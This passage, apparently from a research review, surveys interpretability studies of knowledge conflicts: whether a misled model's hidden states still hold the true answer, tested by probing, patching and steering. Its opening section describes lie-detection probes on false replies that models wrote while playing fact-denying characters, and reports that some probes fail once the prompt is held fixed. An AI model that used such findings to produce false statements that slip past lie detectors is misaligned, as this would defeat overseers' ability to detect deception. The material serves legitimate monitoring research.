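Von Klinski and colleagues object that Sturgeon and colleagues put the false statements in the user's turn, which leaves it unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the assistant's turn, but those statements were also prewritten. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used replies that the models wrote while playing 15 characters who reject established facts. Each prompt described a character without including instructions on how to answer, as in "You are a staunch flat-earther."

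They kept only questions that each model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so every false reply contradicted a known answer. They then tested eight existing truth and lie probes and one of their own in two ways. In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, both the true and the false reply followed the character's prompt. The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes.

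| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B, own prompts | Llama, same prompt | Gemma 3 27B, own prompts | Gemma, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

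Several probes that seemed to work with separate prompts failed when the prompt was the same. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row, succeeded, so the hidden states still distinguish the known answer from the character's answer even while the model is playing a role in which it would give the false one.

The probe did worst on characters from fiction. In Gemma, its AUROC with the same prompt was 0.69 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter and 0.999 for an astrologer. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn fictional worlds in such detail that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real world.

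### A changed belief or a role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the conversations make Gemma play a role rather than change what it believes. Their best evidence is the two-sided debate, in which Gemma switches sides with every turn. It would do this if it were playing both speakers, but should not if it had become convinced of its own consciousness. Role-play is also consistent with the partial recovery after a single critical exchange and with the small effect of stories, in which the model speaks as an author.

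They also cite the similar results for replayed and live conversations, but this is weaker evidence because both readings would predict similar results from similar text. A transformer's hidden states depend only on the text it has processed, so a replayed reply has the same effect as the same words generated live.

Some results fit a changed belief at least as well as they fit role-play. The reversal occurred in a probe trained to ignore opposite day, persisted through the later layers and did not fully disappear after the correction, although a lingering role could also explain why some of it remained. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model has no memory of a conversation beyond its text. If "belief" means only what the model represents as true at a given point in the conversation, the swings in the debate could be rapid changes of belief.

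It is easier to test whether the known answer remains readable, and Von Klinski and colleagues found that it usually does. Like Lampinen and colleagues, they used Gemma 3 27B. Both groups also trained their probes on cases where the prompt required wrong answers. But Von Klinski and colleagues gave the model a one-sentence role and a single question, which is much milder than a conversation in which the model has already made many false claims. They list this as a limitation, since models often drift into such roles over long conversations.

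The evidence from long conversations is narrow, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few. They note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing, and they have not identified the mechanism behind the reversal. Applying von Klinski and colleagues' probe at each turn of the chakras script would show whether its output also reverses there. If it did, a new probe trained on answers from that stage could show whether the known answer had become unreadable or had only moved to another direction.

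## Recovering the known answer from a misled model

When a false sentence leads a model to answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris", researchers can test in three ways whether "Paris" is still recoverable. They can try to decode it from the hidden state of the misled run, replace part of that state with the same part from a run without the false sentence, or steer the model back towards the known answer.

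| Test | What success shows | Why failure is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the answer from the misled run | The state contains information that identifies the answer, whether or not the model uses it | The probe may be unable to read the form in which the state holds the answer |
| Patch in a state from the clean run | The patched location can control the answer | The answer may depend on several locations at once |
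| Steer with one vector for all questions | The model can still produce the answer while processing the conflict prompt | The vector or its strength may not suit that question |

A successful patch may itself supply the answer, because the clean state already contains whatever leads to "Paris". The model would then answer "Paris" even if the false sentence had completely erased it from the misled run, so the patch's success does not show that the answer survived there. A steering vector averaged over many questions contains almost nothing about France in particular, so if adding it restores "Paris", the answer must come from the model's own processing of the conflict prompt.

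Patches often fail even when the source run includes reasoning that the target run lacks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. On average, only 17% of these states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the states may not have contained the answer, and others may have contained it in a form the direct run couldn't use.

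### Decoding the right value after a wrong answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested decoding on values stated in the prompt rather than remembered facts. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must then give KEY1's value. In the other, the prompt gives a single key three values in turn, and the model must give the first. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. Its probe columns cover only trials in which the model chose a wrong value from about 50 candidates.

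| Task | Filler tokens after each value | Model correct | Probe correct, middle layer | Probe correct, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues describe the gap between the probe and the model in terms of information. Let $V$ be the right value, $H$ the final hidden state and $Y$ the model's choice among the candidates. Because the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the choice can't contain more information about $V$ than the state does:

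$$I(V;Y)\le I(V;H)$$

If a probe's predictions carry more information about $V$ than the model's choices do, the model is leaving some of the available information unused.

They compare the probe with a chance level of about 2%, or one candidate in 50. But only two values appear in the first task and three in the second, so a probe that detected which values had appeared and guessed among them would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 33% in the second. It could do better by avoiding the value the model was about to output. Only the 73.9% clearly exceeds the rate expected from this kind of guessing, and even that could partly reflect the trace that any word in the prompt leaves through contextual entrainment.

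*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses a stricter design. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens and ends with a query naming one of the nouns. The pairings change on every trial, so a probe can't learn them in training. Guessing among the eight action words would be right 12.5% of the time. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe found the right word on an average of 32% of failed trials, and on 65% in the best case, OPT-1.3B. When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the query, the probe's answer tended to change with it, which shows that the probe was using the pairing and not just which words were present.

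They then used the probe's output to correct the model. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they moved the hidden state $h$ from the average state for the model's word towards the average state for the probe's word:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,|h|\,\frac{\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{output}}}{|\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{output}}|}$$

The formula does not use the correct answer. The failed run itself determines the target, so a repair is good evidence that the run contained the right pairing. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average and from 32.3% to 75.2% in Pythia-1.4B. Random vectors of the same length repaired at most 18% of failures in any model.

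As a check, Ravulapalli and colleagues also steered towards the correct word regardless of what the probe had found. This repaired every failure in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. A failed repair in that model is weak evidence about whether the information was there, because even steering towards the correct word rarely worked at the chosen layer. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which probes could detect errors that were hard to correct.

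In the case closest to a knowledge conflict, a later line in the prompt overwrote a pairing. The probe found the right word on only about 31% of Pythia-1.4B's failures, close to the baseline at matched difficulty. Remembered facts are harder to test because the model's internal state also represents "France", and a probe trained on many countries could itself learn that France goes with "Paris". Researchers would have to test the probe on countries it wasn't trained on to show that the model had retrieved the answer.

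### Readable information that doesn't reach the answer

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The probe can use any direction that fits its training labels, but the model's later layers use only certain directions. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is how far "Paris" leads "Lyon" in the output, and the second is positive whenever the known answer is "Paris". In the state (−2, 3), the model answers "Lyon", although a probe on the second coordinate gets the answer right. The probe would be just as accurate if no part of the model used that coordinate.

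Sometimes information about the correct answer reaches a model's output scores but doesn't change its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO" did almost as well, at 0.887.

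The model ranked most of the conclusions correctly but was too biased towards "YES". If "YES" leads by 4 for a valid conclusion and by 2 for an invalid one, the model says "YES" to both. Subtracting 3 from each lead corrects the second answer without changing the first. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number to subtract, about 2.9, and tested it on arguments with a different logical structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect, mostly by shifting the leads in the same way.

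The researchers distinguish three situations in which the answers themselves are uninformative. If the logits rank the cases well, the output is miscalibrated. If only a probe ranks them well, the information is concealed from the output. If neither does, there is nothing a linear method can detect. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 above that of the logits, so almost nothing was concealed. Some of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises.

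A single correction can't fix every error in the output step. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", the AUROC of its logits fell as low as 0.03, almost a complete reversal. The same problem could affect studies of knowledge conflict that use multiple-choice letters.

These experiments contained no misleading context, but the same check would be useful in a knowledge conflict. A passage might raise the score of the answer it states by a similar amount whether that answer is true or false. The model would then answer "Lyon" even if its knowledge still reduced that answer's lead. Researchers could test this by comparing the leads of true and false context answers. If false answers had consistently smaller leads, the model's knowledge would be affecting the output without being strong enough to change the answer.

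### Patching code with misleading names

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* uses 45 sets of short Python programs to study conflicts between what code does and what its names or comments suggest. In one set, the original program checks for even numbers. One misleading version changes only the wording, from "even" to "odd", and another changes only the code. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the programs' output. Their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when the wording and the code disagreed, and many of their errors matched the misleading wording.

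The researchers then copied hidden states between the model's runs on the consistent and conflicting versions, one position and layer at a time. A recovery of 0 means the copied state had no effect, and 1 means it shifted the balance between the two outputs to its value in the other run.

| Position of the copied state | Layer with the largest effect | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or symbol | About 2 | 1.01 |
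| Influential tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The values near 1 are expected, since these patches almost replace the changed word or the output itself. The tokens in between are more informative because they show where the model carries the effect of the change. A run typically had only one such token. The median of 0.52 overstates the effect of an ordinary token, since it includes only tokens that reached at least 0.3 and uses each one's value at its best layer.

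If the code has changed, "recovery" here means that a successful patch moves the model towards the consistent program's output, which is wrong for the new code. Copying states from the conflicting run into the consistent one gave similar results. The experiment therefore shows where the changed text affects the prediction, but it can't show whether a misled model had also worked out what the code would do.

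### Interactions that single patches miss

Patching one location at a time can also fail to distinguish two explanations of why the model answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris". Suppose one head copies "Lyon" from the context and another recalls "Paris", and changing the first doesn't alter the second's output. The two heads' effects might simply add up, or the context head might also halve the memory head's influence. The table shows invented values for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon".

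| Heads switched off | Lead if effects add up | Lead if the context head halves recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Context head | 2 | 2 |
| Memory head | −3 | −3 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

The two accounts predict the same results unless the researcher switches off both heads. If the heads' effects add up, the memory head contributes 2 whether the context head is on or off. In the other account, it contributes 2 with the context head on and 4 with it off, which would mean that the context weakens the known answer's influence as well as outweighing it.

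Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem in general. Let $a$ be the output of an earlier component and $b$ the output of a later one that depends on it through $b=ma+c$. Patching the earlier component moves both outputs along that line. Patching the later one leaves $a$ at its original value $a_0$. The following term is zero in both cases:

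$$g=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

Adding any multiple of $g$ to an explanation therefore doesn't change any of its predictions for single patches. If explanations are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches miss 30% of the independent ways two explanations can differ when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

In tests on real models by Kadu and colleagues, patching a single component always detected at least some of an interaction. But in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction they looked for showed up over ten times more strongly, measured by its mean square, when they patched both components together.

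The direct way to test whether effects add up is to run all the combinations, as in the table above. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected heads in GPT-2 small that help it choose the right name in a sentence. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the two effects nearly added up. Effects may not add up this way in knowledge conflicts, where Li and colleagues found that removing ten heads together helped less than removing three.

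### One direction for choosing between memory and context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate a model's choice of source (the context or its own knowledge) from the content of its answer. They gave models a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to follow it, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey both instructions. The prompts in each pair differ only in the instruction, so any difference between their hidden states must come from it.

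When Minder and colleagues copied the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token from the "ignore" run into the "follow" run, the model switched to the known answer. A similar patch in the other direction made it switch to the context answer, but that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that the middle layers determine which source the model uses and later layers bring in the answer. The known and context answers also entered at partly different layers. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly describes remembered and contextual information as passing through largely separate attention circuits and coexisting without one directly suppressing the other.

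Minder and colleagues then trained a vector $u$ of length 1 at layer 16, so that exchanging only the part of the state along $u$ would exchange the answers. To steer the model, they set that part to a fixed value $c$:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u+c\,u$$

They used −6 for memory and +6 for context and removed the instruction from the prompt. The table shows pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the known answer in the memory setting and the context answer in the context setting.

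| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction in the prompt | Steering, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task | 95% | 83% |
| Instruction-tuned, no further training | 45% | 73% |
| Base model with ten examples | 25% | 88% |

The direction came from the fine-tuned model but also worked in the other two versions, so fine-tuning probably didn't create it. When given no examples, the base model scored 0% with or without steering, which Minder and colleagues attribute to it not being trained to follow instructions.

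The intervention used the same value, −6, for every question, so it can't have supplied the answer "Paris". In the successful cases, the model could therefore still produce the known answer after reading the false statement. But later layers could have retrieved "Paris" after the intervention, so these cases don't show that it was already present at layer 16, or that the model retrieved it at all in the original misled run.

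### Steering with sparse features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, developed a method called SpARE that edits individual features from a sparse autoencoder. They first collected states from conflict prompts and grouped them by whether the model gave the known or the context answer. They kept the features whose activity carried the most information about that choice and sorted them by the answer they accompanied. To steer towards memory, SpARE reduces the context features and raises the memory features:

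$$z_i^-=\min(z_i,\,z_i^{C}),\qquad z_i^+=\max(z_i^{M}-z_i,\,0)$$

$$h'=h+\alpha\big[g(z^+)-g(z^-)\big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the current activity of feature $i$, and $z_i^C$ and $z_i^M$ are its average levels for context answers and known answers, respectively. These averages are set to zero for features outside the relevant group. The function $g$ turns features back into a hidden state. For a memory feature with a target level of 5, the method adds 2 if the current level is 3 and nothing if it is already 6.

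On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages, SpARE raised the share of questions for which Llama-3-8B gave the known answer from 26.6% to 47.5%. When used to favour the answer in the passage instead, it raised the share of those answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. Every method Zhao and colleagues compared was less effective at moving the model towards its memory than towards the context.

Removing only the context features made the model give neither answer, and adding only the memory features worked worse than no steering. If the known answer had been present but suppressed by the context answer, removing the context features might have recovered it, as removing attention heads did for Jin and colleagues. But removing the features may also have damaged parts of the state that the model needs for any answer, so this is weak evidence that "Paris" was missing.

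Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that SpARE edits many features that contribute little. In Gemma-2-9B, some single features steered better than the whole set. They raised each feature separately, recorded which other features became more active, and kept those that became more active in response to many others. Steering with these features (eight in Gemma-2-9B) improved accuracy by an average of 18% over the best method that edits large sets. This shows that a feature can accompany a choice without influencing it much. However, the results don't show that known answers can be recovered, because the team steered only towards the context answer, on questions where the model had ignored the passage.

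### Steering with an average difference

Lou and colleagues need only the average hidden states for clean and conflict prompts. They start with questions that the model answers correctly on its own but wrongly after a false passage. For each layer $l$, they average the state at the last token over all clean prompts and over all conflict prompts, then compute the cosine between the two averages:

$$s^{l}=\frac{\bar x^{l}_{\text{clean}}\cdot\bar x^{l}_{\text{conflict}}}{|\bar x^{l}_{\text{clean}}|\,|\bar x^{l}_{\text{conflict}}|}$$

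They choose the layer where the cosine between the clean and conflict averages is lowest, but exclude the final layer if its separation only reflects the answer the model is about to give. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this is layer 10. The steering vector is the clean average minus the conflict average at that layer, so a positive strength $\alpha$ favours known answers and a negative one favours context answers. They add the vector at the last token of each new conflict prompt and choose the size of $\alpha$ using separate validation questions.

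On the NQ-Swap test questions, steering raised the share of replies containing only the known answer from 33.7% to 56.8%. Steering in the opposite direction raised the share containing only the context answer from 49.4% to 55.5%. Vectors from randomly divided prompts had almost no effect. SpARE restored slightly more known answers in this model, at 58.7%. The gain from steering with the average difference ranged from 8.1 points in Qwen3-8B to 48.1 in Gemma-2-9B.

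Lou and colleagues also gave Llama up to eight contexts that supported the wrong answer.

| Contexts | Known answer, unsteered | Known answer, steered | Net gain as a share of all other replies | Context answer, unsteered | Context answer, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 56.8% | 35% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 36% | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 53.6% | 38% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
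| 8 | 17.1% | 47.9% | 37% | 73.5% | 74.8% |

As contexts were added, the model gave the known answer less often, even with steering. But the net gain from steering stayed between 35% and 38% of the replies that had not given the known answer without it. This share should have fallen if additional contexts progressively erased the answer. The result fits better with the model increasingly preferring the context answer while the known answer remains about as easy to recover.

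The controls make it less clear that the vector captures a choice between sources. Vectors from agreeing or irrelevant passages also restored many known answers, so much of the effect that steering reverses may be a general response to added text. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study consistent with this, in which six models did not use their own knowledge in over 60% of cases even when the added text was irrelevant.

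Steering towards context answers separates the vectors more clearly. The table shows the change in the share of context answers, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Vector from contradicting text | From agreeing text | From irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | +14.8 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| MacNoise | +17.1 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
| MemoTrap | +27.3 | +20.2 | +17.8 |
| CounterFact | +3.3 | −3.2 | −5.7 |

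Except on MemoTrap, the controls produced little of the contradicting vector's effect, or produced the opposite effect. So part of the vector seems specific to the conflict, though that part may matter more for accepting a false answer than for returning to a known one.

### Answers that do not return

After steering with a single context, 43.2% of Llama's replies on NQ-Swap still didn't give the known answer alone. Some of these may be partial recoveries, because replies that mention both answers go in a separate category. This includes replies that reject the false answer, such as "The correct answer should be 23, not 360."

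Other answers didn't change. In one example, the context places the George V Coast in Africa, while the known answer is Antarctica. The model kept answering "Africa" as Lou and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 3. At the highest setting, it added that the region was of great scientific interest for its geology and geography. That sounds more like Antarctica, but one vague remark is very weak evidence that the model still represented the right continent.

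Steering towards known answers can also introduce errors when there is no conflicting context. In that setting, it lowered accuracy from 100% to 98.0% on ParaConflict, 88.8% on CounterFact, 84.2% on MemoTrap and 80.8% on MacNoise. Some failures on conflict prompts may therefore come from the steering itself.

The number of failures also depends on where and how researchers steer the model. When Lou and colleagues moved the intervention from the end of the question to a position they call the answer-final token, the share of known answers in Llama rose from 56.8% to 65.6%, so at least some of the answers that the original method failed to restore were recoverable. A vector learned on NQ-Swap raised the share of known answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, where the vector from contradicting text in the control experiment reached 54.4%. The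 same vector may also need a different strength or even the opposite sign in another setting, such as after a long conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found.

Some known answers may still be lost during a misled run. Paraselli and colleagues found that a false statement can reduce recall at the subject's position, and a vector added at the last token doesn't change the states at earlier positions. Researchers could look for lost answers by trying several methods on the same questions. If a probe tested on new facts couldn't find "Antarctica", and neither removing heads nor steering at several layers and positions restored it, erasure would be a much more likely explanation for that question.
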